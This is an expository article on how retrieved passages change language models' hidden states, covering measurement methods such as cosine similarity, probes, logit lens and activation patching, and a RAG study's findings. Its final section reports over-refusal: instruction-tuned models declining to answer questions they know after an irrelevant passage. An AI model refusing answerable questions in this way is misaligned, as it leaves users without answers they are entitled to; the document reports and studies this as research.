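# How context changes hidden representations in language models relative to their stored knowledge

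## Hidden states, stored knowledge and supplied text

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Its answer to a question can come from two sources. *Parametric knowledge*, or stored knowledge, is what the model can use to answer without supporting text in the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines it as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Contextual knowledge* is what a reader can take from text supplied with the question in the prompt. To produce an answer, the model computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token at every layer. These vectors are its *hidden states*, and they change when a passage is added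 before the question. Researchers compare the states with and without the passage to learn how the two sources combine.

The practical setting for much of this research is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents that match a user's question and adds them to the prompt before the language model answers. Developers use RAG because a model's stored knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, and retraining the model to correct it is expensive.

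*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) distinguishes relevant, distracting and random passages, using the example question "Who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967?" The answer is Jimi Hendrix. A *relevant* passage contains the correct answer or partial information that directly supports it. The example, from a text about guitar showmanship, names Hendrix and says he apparently felt that nothing else would upstage the destruction by Pete Townshend and Keith Moon of The Who. A *distracting* passage is close to the question in meaning but does not support the answer, and it may mislead. The example, from the notes to a playlist, mentions Monterey Pop and 1967 and contains the words "smash it up, burn it up", but does not mention Hendrix. A *random* passage neither resembles the question nor helps answer it. The example is about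 the casting of Warren Beatty in *Splendour in the Grass* and Richard Beymer in *West Side Story*.

### From the prompt to the first word of the answer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers or variants of that design. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in detail. Software first splits the prompt into tokens. For a chat model, it also wraps the prompt in a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The model then looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Embeddings have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At this point the vector for a token such as "Monterey" depends only on the token itself, so it is the same in every prompt.

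The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the small Qwen model with which Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, followed the recall of stored facts. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and for the token at position $i$ each head computes

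$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of trained weights. The coefficients $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. To obtain them, the head computes a *query* from the vector at position $i$ and a *key* from the vector at each position $j$, and the positions whose keys best match the query get the largest coefficients. Suppose that the prompt contains the relevant passage. A head at the end of the prompt whose query matches the key at "Hendrix" will add a transformed copy of the "Hendrix" vector to the vector at the end. Since $j$ never exceeds $i$, information flows only forwards: the question's tokens can draw on a passage in front of them, while the passage's own vectors stay the same whatever question comes after it.

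The feed-forward block treats each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x_i) = g(x_i W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

Here $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are two more trained matrices and $g$ is a simple non-linear function. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of this formula as a memory lookup. On this reading, each column of $W_{in}$ detects a pattern in the incoming vector, and when it responds, the block adds the matching row of $W_{out}$. A block could then turn a vector that represents guitar-burning at Monterey into one that makes "Hendrix" a more likely prediction, even with no passage in the prompt. Augenstein suspects that the attention matrices, which are also trained weights, store knowledge too, because her group could remove most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers it examined without much effect on the predictions.

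Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. After $L$ layers the state at the last position $n$ is

$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( A_n^{l} + F_n^{l} \right)$$

with $x_n^0$ the embedding and $A_n^l$ and $F_n^l$ the outputs of layer $l$'s attention and feed-forward blocks at that position. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and different parts of the vector space can hold different information at the same time. Elhage and colleagues developed this picture on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, so their detailed results about such models may not carry over. The addition itself is part of the design of large models as well, and Liang, Ceccatelli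 and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe current ones in the same terms.

After the last layer, the model rescales the state (the final normalization) and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's *unembedding vector*. The result is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The model predicts the first token of the answer directly from only one position, the *last prompt token*, which is the final token before the answer begins. Wei and colleagues point out that, because of the chat template, this may not be the last word of the question. In the Monterey prompt, it may be part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This marker has no connection with guitars, so the model's layers must have added any information about Hendrix in its final state. That state determines the probabilities for only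 the first answer token, which may be only a piece of "Jimi". The model then appends the chosen token to the prompt and computes the next one. Yeh and Li analyze the last prompt token and acknowledge that this leaves out what happens at the passage's own tokens and later in the answer.

### How each source reaches the last token

When the same model runs on the Monterey question alone and then with a passage in front of it, the last token, its embedding and the weights are the same in both runs. The feed-forward blocks and the normalization take their input from one position at a time, so the passage can affect the last token's state only through attention. (The passage also pushes that token to a later position, but most current models bring in position inside attention as well.) Stored knowledge doesn't have to be carried over from the passage, because the weights act at every position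 in both runs.

Attention can carry stored knowledge as well as supplied text, and supplied text can change what the feed-forward blocks produce. In the question-only run, the marker at the end gets even the topic of the question through attention. A stored fact can form at the question's subject first and then move to the end. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) describes the subject of a question, such as "The Space Needle", as a hotspot for recall from stored memory when the prompt holds no other text. When there is a passage, attention brings in information from it, so the feed-forward blocks in later layers receive a different input and give a different output. The gap between the two runs at a late layer therefore contains both material from the passage and any changes the passage has made to the model's recall.

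Some recent models are hybrids, which replace most of their standard attention with a form that needs less computation. Yeh and Li tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, and the Qwen model is a hybrid. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, three quarters of its layers use a form of *linear attention* and the rest use standard attention. Standard attention keeps a separate record of every earlier token. Linear attention compresses them all into a state of fixed size and updates it token by token, which is fast but weak at exact recall, so the model uses both. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied two other families of hybrids and found that linear attention builds the query and standard attention uses it to look up the text. The argument above holds for hybrids if "attention" covers both kinds of layer.

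### Stored answers, context answers and final answers

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, distinguish three answers to a question that comes with a passage. The *no-context answer* is the one the model recalls from stored knowledge. The *context answer* is the one it would give from the passage alone. The *final answer* is the one it produces with both sources available. Researchers can observe the no-context answer by leaving out the passage. The context answer is harder to isolate because the model still uses the weights that hold its stored knowledge when it reads the passage. Islam and colleagues try to isolate it with prompts that instruct the model to follow only the text or only its own knowledge.

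If a model correctly answers "Jimi Hendrix" both without and with the supplied text, the second answer doesn't show whether the model copied the name from the text, recalled it from stored knowledge, or did both. This is the main reason to examine hidden states.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, sort the relations between stored and supplied knowledge into four types, which the Monterey question can illustrate with some adjustment:

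- Agreement, which they term *supportive*. The model can answer "Jimi Hendrix" unaided and the passage contains the same answer.
- Conflict. Someone has edited the passage so that Pete Townshend burns the guitar, while the model's stored answer is still Hendrix.
- Each source supplies a part, the *complementary* case. The question is now in which city the man who burned his guitar at Monterey was born. The passage provides Hendrix, and the model has to recall Seattle.
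- Irrelevant text. The passage has no bearing on the answer, so the model has to rely on what it has stored.

Islam and colleagues add another case, where the two sources agree but the model still produces something else. Their definition of irrelevant text also requires that the model ignore it and answer from memory, which real models often fail to do. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but fails when a passage about medieval poetry precedes the question.

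These four relations differ from Yeh and Li's three kinds of passage. "Relevant", "distracting" and "random" describe how a passage relates to the question and its correct answer, whereas agreement and conflict depend on what a particular model has stored. The Hendrix passage confirms one model's answer and supplies a fact that another model lacks. If a model wrongly recalls Townshend, even an accurate passage conflicts with its stored knowledge. Yeh and Li therefore first ask each model every question without documents. Questions that it answers correctly are *easy* for that model and the rest are *hard*. Of 200 questions from PopQA, a collection about little-known facts, 66 were easy for Gemma3-27B and 152 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Cheng and colleagues instead discarded every fact that the model could not supply unaided, so their experiments have no counterpart to the hard questions.

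Even when papers use the same term, they may not mean the same thing by it. For a question about the shape of the earth, Cheng and colleagues' example of irrelevant text is that the earth orbits the sun, which is much closer to the playlist notes than to the passage about film casting. Yeh and Li had a language model label the passages and told it to count a passage as distracting if it merely stays on the topic or if it contradicts the correct answer, so their distracting class can include outright conflicts.

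### What the passage does to the state

The *no-context state* is the hidden state at the last prompt token when the model receives only the question. The *representation shift* is the difference between this state and the hidden state at the same layer and token when the model also receives a passage. The central question is whether supplied text moves the hidden state away from the no-context state, leaves it where it was, or moves it away in earlier layers and back before the output.

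Yeh and Li found that in the final layer of instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, random text tended to shift the hidden state a lot and relevant text only a little. They had expected roughly the opposite, with relevant text shifting the state more, especially on hard questions, because it adds new information. A small shift can mean that the model made little use of the passage, or that the passage and the stored knowledge favour the same first word. A shift also need not concern the answer itself. Wei and colleagues distinguish the *content* in a hidden state, the knowledge that supports an answer, from *routing*, the information that directs later layers to that knowledge, and a passage could alter either.

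There are three competing views of how supplied text interacts with a model's stored knowledge. Yeh and Li hold that relevant text mostly confirms the stored knowledge, so the model's hidden state stays close to its no-context state or returns to it in the later layers. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that models take a "shortcut" to the supplied text and make little use of stored knowledge when such text is available. The third view is that the stored answer and the answer from the text both remain available inside the model, and a separate signal determines which one it uses. Islam and colleagues describe a version of this view by Minder and colleagues (2025), in which the signal is a single direction in the hidden state.

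## How researchers measure the change in a hidden state

Researchers measure how a passage changes a model's hidden state by running the same question twice, once alone and once after the passage, and comparing the vectors at the same token and layer. Below, $h_0$ is the no-context state, $h_c$ is the with-context state, and $\Delta = h_c - h_0$ is the representation shift.

Yeh and Li compared each question alone with the same question after a relevant, a distracting or a random passage. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, used the same design for knowledge conflicts. They added false claims, presented as fact, to 300 multiple-choice exam questions from two collections. They kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly without the claim and switched to the false answer with it, so they have no comparison with cases in which the model kept its correct answer.

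Each hidden state has thousands of entries, and every measure reduces the difference between two states to a few numbers. Besides using the common measures below, some researchers score what each attention or feed-forward block contributes, learn directions that track how much the model relies on the passage, or measure how sparse a state is.

### An example with three axes

Suppose a hidden state has only three entries. The first is a component that all the model's states share, the second is support for the stored answer, and the third is support for the answer in the passage. When the question about the burning guitar at Monterey is asked alone, the state is $h_0 = (10, 2, 0)$, and the model answers "Hendrix". With a passage in which someone has replaced Hendrix with Townshend, the state is $h_c = (10, 0, 2)$. The unembedding vector for "Hendrix" is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the one for "Townshend"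 is $(0, 0, 1)$, so the model now prefers "Townshend".

The most common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h_0, h_c) = \frac{h_0 \cdot h_c}{\|h_0\|\,\|h_c\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the states $(10, 2, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 2)$, the dot product is 100 and both lengths are $\sqrt{104}$, so the cosine is $100/104 \approx 0.96$. The two states are almost the same by this measure because the large entry they share outweighs the two small ones that decide the answer. If we subtract $(10, 0, 0)$ from both, we get $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$, and the cosine is 0.

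### Why hidden states tend to look alike

Real hidden states have the same problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measures it as *anisotropy*, the average cosine between the states of randomly chosen tokens, and traces most of it to a few "rogue" dimensions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared 5,000 random pairs of states at each layer of 21 models and found an average cosine as high as 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.74 for CodeLlama, even at the layer where its states were least alike.

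A raw cosine means little without the average for random pairs at the same layer. A cosine of 0.96 between the hidden states with and without a passage is a small change in a layer where unrelated states average 0.74. In a layer where they average 0.99, it is a larger change than a switch of topic usually causes.

The usual remedy is to subtract the mean. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compute

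$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu$$

before taking the cosine, where $\mu$ is the average of the states for 5,000 words at the same layer and in the same kind of prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre the states in this way for every metric they report.

The result of centering depends on which states go into the mean. If $\mu$ is the average of only the two states being compared, subtracting it leaves two exactly opposite vectors, and their cosine is −1 regardless of how the passage changed the state. The mean has to come from a larger set of prompts, and even then centering doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's states for different demographic groups with survey data. Centering raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered it within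 each of the three types of group for which the paper reports it, in one case from 0.46 to 0.38.

### How normalization turns a state into scores

Whether a change in the final state alters the answer depends on the normalization that comes just before the scores. Most current models use RMS normalization, which divides a state with $d$ entries by their root mean square, $\|h\|/\sqrt{d}$, and then multiplies each entry by a trained factor. As Zhang and Lin do, we can fold these factors into the unembedding vector $w_y$ of each token $y$. The token's score is then

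$$s_y(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h \cdot w_y}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{d}\;\|w_y\| \cos(h, w_y)$$

If a passage shrinks the whole state $h$ to $ch$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, the factor $c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of every score, so the scores stay the same. Rotating the state changes its angle to at least some of the unembedding vectors, which changes the scores for those vectors.

For a small shift, the change in the score is approximately

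$$\Delta s_y \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h_0\|}\Big(\Delta \cdot w_y - (\hat{h}_0 \cdot \Delta)(\hat{h}_0 \cdot w_y)\Big)$$

where $\hat{h}_0$ is $h_0$ scaled to length 1. The first term measures how far the shift points towards the answer's vector, and the second corrects for the part of the shift that only changes the state's length. If $\Delta = -\beta h_0$, which is pure shrinking, the two terms cancel.

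This holds only for the final state. In the middle of the network, later blocks still add their outputs to the residual stream, so a state that has shrunk counts for less in the sum.

A passage can also lower an answer's score just by making the hidden state longer. If it adds a vector of length $b$ at right angles to both $h_0$ and $w_y$, the numerator stays the same and the score falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + b^2/\|h_0\|^2}$. Zhang and Lin call this dilution, and they test for it with the *norm ratio*, $\|h_0\|/\|h_c\|$, which reflects changes in the state's length but not in its direction. Under dilution the ratio should be clearly below 1. They measured 0.978 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.01 in Qwen-3-4B and 1.06 in GLM-4-9B, although the correct answer's score fell sharply in all three.

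To measure direction, Zhang and Lin compute the cosine between the shift and the correct answer's unembedding vector:

$$\cos(\Delta, w_y) = \frac{\Delta \cdot w_y}{\|\Delta\|\,\|w_y\|}$$

A value of −1 would mean that the passage pushes the state directly away from the correct answer. The measured averages were −0.060 in Llama, −0.115 in Qwen and −0.146 in GLM. Values near zero are hard to interpret because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's states, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

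The table compares these measures for three possible with-context states. The no-context state is always $(10, 2, 0)$, with a score of 0.20 for the stored answer and 0 for the context answer. The scores leave out the constant $\sqrt{d}$.

| With-context state | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting (10, 0, 0) | Norm ratio | Cosine of shift with stored answer | Stored answer's score | Context answer's score |
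|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 2) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| (10, 2, 3) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| (5, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

In the state $(10, 2, 3)$, the support for the stored answer remains, but the passage has added more support for the context answer, so the context answer wins. The raw cosine is 0.96, the same as for $(10, 0, 2)$, where the support for the stored answer is gone.

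The state $(5, 1, 0)$ is the no-context state at half its length, so the scores are the same. But subtracting the mean lowers the cosine to 0.20, because a fixed mean no longer matches the shared component of the shorter state. Scaling both states to the same length before subtracting avoids this. The shift also has a cosine of −0.20 with the stored answer, which is further from zero than any of Zhang and Lin's averages. GLM's states shrank by about 6 per cent, so some of its negative cosine may come from shrinking, which doesn't affect the scores.

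### Principal component plots and linear probes

Cosines compare two states at a time. To look at hundreds of states together, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of states varies most and plots each state by its position along the first two:

$$z = V^\top (h - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean of the set and the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions. PCA subtracts the mean, so a component that is the same in every state is removed. Large differences between groups are easy to see in the plots, such as a cluster of random-passage states far from all the others.

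PCA can hide small differences that matter, because it ranks directions by variance and not by their effect on the answer. In an extreme case, Holmström and colleagues fed models the same sentences in ten languages and found that two components held 98 per cent of the variance in some layers of Qwen3-8B. A classifier given only the main components identified the language no better than chance, while one given only the components PCA would have discarded was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time.

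The axes also depend on which states are in the set. Yeh and Li found that random passages moved the states of instruction-tuned models a long way, so the states for random passages strongly influence the axes. As a result, the states for relevant passages and for the question alone may look closer together than they would in a plot of their own.

Partly for this reason, Yeh and Li back up their plots with linear probes. For each pair of conditions, such as no passage and random passage, they reduced the states to 16 principal components, scaled each to length 1, and trained a linear classifier on 80 per cent of them to tell the conditions apart. They tested it on the rest and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Besides its accuracy, they report the average distance of the $N$ test states $x_i$ from the classifier's boundary:

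$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|w \cdot x_i + b|}{\|w\|}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's trained weights and bias.

Accuracy shows whether two groups differ consistently, and distance shows by how much. For Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the probe distinguished random passages from no passage without error, and the average distance between the two groups was 0.78. It also distinguished relevant passages from no passage with high accuracy, but the distance was only 0.31.

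The distance also needs a baseline, because the formula takes absolute values and states on the wrong side of the boundary add to it. In an early layer, where the same kind of probe could not tell relevant passages from random ones (accuracy 0.49), the distance was still 0.18. A probe will also use any consistent difference between the prompts, including their length. Its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

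### Reading a layer as words

None of these measures except the angle to an unembedding vector refers to an answer. The *logit lens* does so more directly. It applies the output step to a state from an earlier layer $l$, as if the model had stopped there:

$$\text{scores}_l = W_U\, h_l$$

$W_U$ is the matrix of all the unembedding vectors. Researchers often apply the final normalization first. In the three-axis example, the lens would detect the flip that the cosine misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a typical reading from a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B, in which the token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rise to first place by the last layer.

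The lens works at any token position. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied it to the last token of a question's subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor", none of which appeared in the prompt. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject.

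Its main weakness is the assumption that earlier layers use the same format as the last one. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of how models use context, describes a correction called the *tuned lens*, which first passes the state through a trained translator for its layer:

$$\text{scores}_l = W_U (A_l h_l + b_l)$$

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) explains that the training makes the translated distribution match the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This makes readings of early layers more reliable, but the translator may learn to predict the final answer from clues that the model has not yet turned into an answer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that, with either lens, later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token at layer 10, and information the model uses may never appear as a top token.

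### Interventions

Distances and lenses describe what has changed in a state. Researchers test whether the answer depends on that change by altering the state and running the rest of the model's computation.

*Activation patching* copies a vector from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves an internal vector. In a run of the Colosseum prompt, the researcher then overwrites the matching vector with the saved one, lets the remaining layers finish, and checks how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have changed. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) expresses the effect as

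$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupt}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $s$ is the score of the clean run's answer. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the answer.

In the Monterey case, a researcher could copy the last token's state from the question-only run into the run with the Townshend passage. At the final layer, this must restore "Hendrix" because that state alone determines the scores, so the result would be trivial. At a middle layer, it may or may not restore "Hendrix", because later layers can still use information from the passage about Townshend.

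Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the copy matters. Copying from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose a model can get "Hendrix" both from a relevant passage and from its stored knowledge. Disrupting either route alone leaves the answer intact, so a researcher who tests only for necessity might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Models also have backup components that become active when others fail. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

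Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts affects the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the score and the method of corruption also affect the result, and that some corruptions may put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

*Attention blocking*, or attention knockout, cuts a route between two positions. Geva and colleagues introduced it for factual recall. A head computes its attention weights as

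$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key, $d_k$ is their number of entries, and $M_{ij}$ is normally 0 for positions that the token may attend to. Setting $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero, so position $i$ gets nothing directly from position $j$ at that layer. Geva and colleagues did this in every head over a window of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in GPT-2. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. They stress that the method finds where information travels, not where it is stored. Wadhwa and colleagues apply it to questions with supplied text. For models without standard attention, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocks the equivalent routes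 in state-space models and finds a similar dependence on the subject, which suggests that researchers could test hybrid models in a comparable way.

Blocking the last token's attention to the passage in the upper layers removes only the direct route. The last token can still attend to the question's tokens, which may have received the answer from the passage in lower layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar limit of patching. Exchanging the states at the text's own tokens at layer 16 changed little, but by then the tokens after the text had already attended to the original states. Exchanging them at layer 8 did have an effect in one of the models.

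*Subspace editing* is more precise than replacing a whole state. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, take a direction $u$ of length 1, form the projection $P = uu^\top$, and replace only the part of the target state $h_t$ that lies along $u$ with the matching part of a source state $h_s$:

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - P)\,h_t + P\,h_s$$

In the three-axis example, let $u = (0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with $(10, 2, 0)$ as the target and $(10, 0, 2)$ as the source. The edited state is $(10, 0, 2)$. Editing along this one direction flips the answer and leaves the shared component unchanged. Minder and colleagues freeze the model and train $u$ until the edit makes the model give the source prompt's answer. Their source and target prompts contain the same passage and question and differ only in whether they instruct the model to follow the passage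 or ignore it.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, Akhil P and Shaik, 2026) shows that a probe can read information from a hidden state at layers well before the ones the model's decision depends on. The study used Laya, a small model that picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one version of the model followed the name 67 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the name from the relevant token's state at every layer. Blocking that token's attention to the name in layers 14 to 17 cut the figure to 16 per cent, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90 per cent. As controls, the researchers blocked the same token's attention to the question, to the other options and to the text, and none of these had any effect. The decision therefore depended on the token attending to the name again about halfway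 through the model. Laya is an encoder, which reads its whole input in both directions, so the layers involved may differ in the models discussed here.

### Controls

Adding a passage changes more than the information in the prompt. It also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can move the state. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured this for prompts with solved examples in front of the question, which were five to eight times as long as the question-only prompts. He replaced the examples with random text of the same length and subtracted the resulting shift:

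$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \big(1 - \cos(h_0, h_{\text{examples}})\big) - \big(1 - \cos(h_0, h_{\text{random}})\big)$$

Random text accounted for 0.252 of a total shift of 0.319 in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.087 of 0.610 in Granite 8B. The raw shift didn't predict which models would benefit from examples. The content part, which remains after subtracting the shift from random text, did predict this, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models. That is a small sample, and without Granite the correlation is 0.50.

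The subtraction compares the sizes of two shifts and ignores their directions. In the three-axis example, the shift that flips the answer has a size of 0.04, so if random text moved the state by 0.04 in an unrelated direction, the content part would be zero. Random text is also unusual in ways other than length, as Ovcharov acknowledges. Yeh and Li found that instruction-tuned models often respond to an irrelevant passage by declining to answer. In those cases, the subtraction would remove the effect of the refusal along with the effect of length.

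A better second baseline is a neutral passage of the same length that the model can attend to but that shouldn't change its answer. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested such filler by hiding a four-digit code in a long text and asking for it at the end. With 32,000 tokens of neutral numbers around the code, the probability Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the correct answer hardly changed. Masking the same filler from attention while keeping the positions of the remaining tokens cut the probability by a factor of about three, probably because such gaps didn't occur in training, so masking is a poor control for length. Statements in the same format as the code, some of which gave it a different value, cut the probability by a factor of more than 100, so neutral filler must not contain anything that competes with the answer. Liu measured answers, not distances between states, so filler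 that doesn't affect the answer may still change the state.

The order of the prompt also matters, because the passage's own vectors can depend on the question only if the question comes first. *Represented but misread*, which exchanges states between a base model and its fine-tuned version, repeated the experiment at layer 16 with the question before the text. Exchanging the states at the text's own tokens still transferred little of the difference between the two versions. But the states after the text, which had transferred much or all of the difference when the question came last, now contributed jointly with the states before and within the text. When a prompt contains several passages, their order can matter too, and Yeh and Li shuffled theirs at random.

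The template should also be the same in both runs. Prompts with a passage often include an extra instruction, such as to answer from the document, which can shift the state even if the passage has no effect. One way to separate the two effects is to keep the instruction in the question-only prompt and leave the space for the passage empty. When researchers compare a base model with an instruction-tuned one, some of the difference between their shifts may come from measuring at different tokens. A base model usually runs without a chat template, so its last prompt token may be a question mark or a colon, while the tuned model's is part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

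## The view that relevant text confirms what the model already holds

Yeh and Li argue that relevant text mostly confirms a model's stored knowledge in a study published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They base this view on five observations about the last prompt token, three at the final layer and two about the layers before it.

### The questions and the passages

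They drew 200 questions at random from each of four collections: TriviaQA, which has quiz questions; PopQA, which covers little-known facts; Natural Questions (NQ), which has real Google searches answerable from Wikipedia; and StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning.

Gemma3-27B had 150 easy questions on TriviaQA, 117 on NQ and 155 on StrategyQA, and Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar totals. On PopQA, Llama4's total of 93 was between Gemma's and Qwen's. Guessing gives the right answer half the time on StrategyQA, so the models probably got some of its "easy" questions right by luck.

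The retrieved passages came from MassiveDS, a database of about 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages and specialist texts, split into 256-word chunks. A search system found the 20 best matches for each question, and a language model sorted them by relevance. A language model also judged each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, counting replies that the document lacked enough information as refusals. Yeh and Li checked 50 cases of each task by hand. They disagreed with the model on one of the 50 answers and on none of the relevant passages, and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the distracting passages indirectly supported the answer.

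They ran each question alone, with a single passage and with a set of four.

### Random text and refusals

Random text moved the final state furthest. Linear probes distinguished the resulting state from the no-context state almost perfectly in every model. On TriviaQA, the average distance from the probe's boundary was 0.78 in Gemma, 0.71 in Llama4 and 0.54 in Qwen. These distances are large, since the states had length 1 and the average therefore cannot exceed 1 when a probe separates two groups of equal size.

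The same passages made the instruction-tuned models refuse to answer, even when the answer was in their stored knowledge. After a random passage, Gemma's base model correctly answered 89.4 per cent of the easy TriviaQA questions, while the tuned model correctly answered 1.7 per cent. The table shows, in per cent, how the tuned Gemma and both versions of Llama4 responded to each kind of passage on TriviaQA.

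| Model | Passage | Easy: correct | Easy: wrong | Easy: refused | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma3, tuned | Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Gemma3, tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |
| Llama4, base | Relevant | 93.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 0.6 |
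| Llama4, base | Distracting | 67.7 | 31.1 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 84.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama4, base | Random | 91.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 86.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama4, tuned | Relevant | 89.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 62.8 | 30.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama4, tuned | Distracting | 34.6 | 26.4 | 39.0 | 11.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama4, tuned | Random | 38.7 | 2.5 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 79.2 |

Suppose Gemma can answer a question with "Jimi Hendrix" without a passage in the prompt. If the prompt also contains the passage about the casting of *West Side Story*, the instruction-tuned model will almost certainly respond that the document doesn't contain the answer, while the base model will usually still answer "Jimi Hendrix". An irrelevant passage is therefore unlikely to block recall by itself. Instruction tuning seems to have trained the model to answer only from the passage.

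This habit of refusing is useful on hard questions. With random text, the base Llama4 gave wrong answers to 86.4 per cent of them, while the tuned version did so for only 12.1 per cent because it refused most of the rest. On easy questions the habit loses correct answers, though how many varies a lot by dataset. After a random passage, the tuned Llama4 kept 38.7 per cent of its easy TriviaQA answers but only 0.4 per cent of its easy PopQA answers. Distracting passages harm base models more than random ones do. On easy PopQA questions, the base Llama4 was right 74.0 per cent of the time with random text and 45.2 per cent with distracting text, and nearly all its failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. Qwen has no public base model, so the comparison covers only two families.

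The refusals complicate the first observation because a refusal usually starts with a different word from an answer. Some of the large shift may therefore reflect the decision to refuse, and the mismatch between passage and question may only have triggered that decision. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2026), from the same conference volume, offers a partial parallel, reporting that noise in the supplied text consistently raises the entropy, or disorder, of a model's hidden representations.

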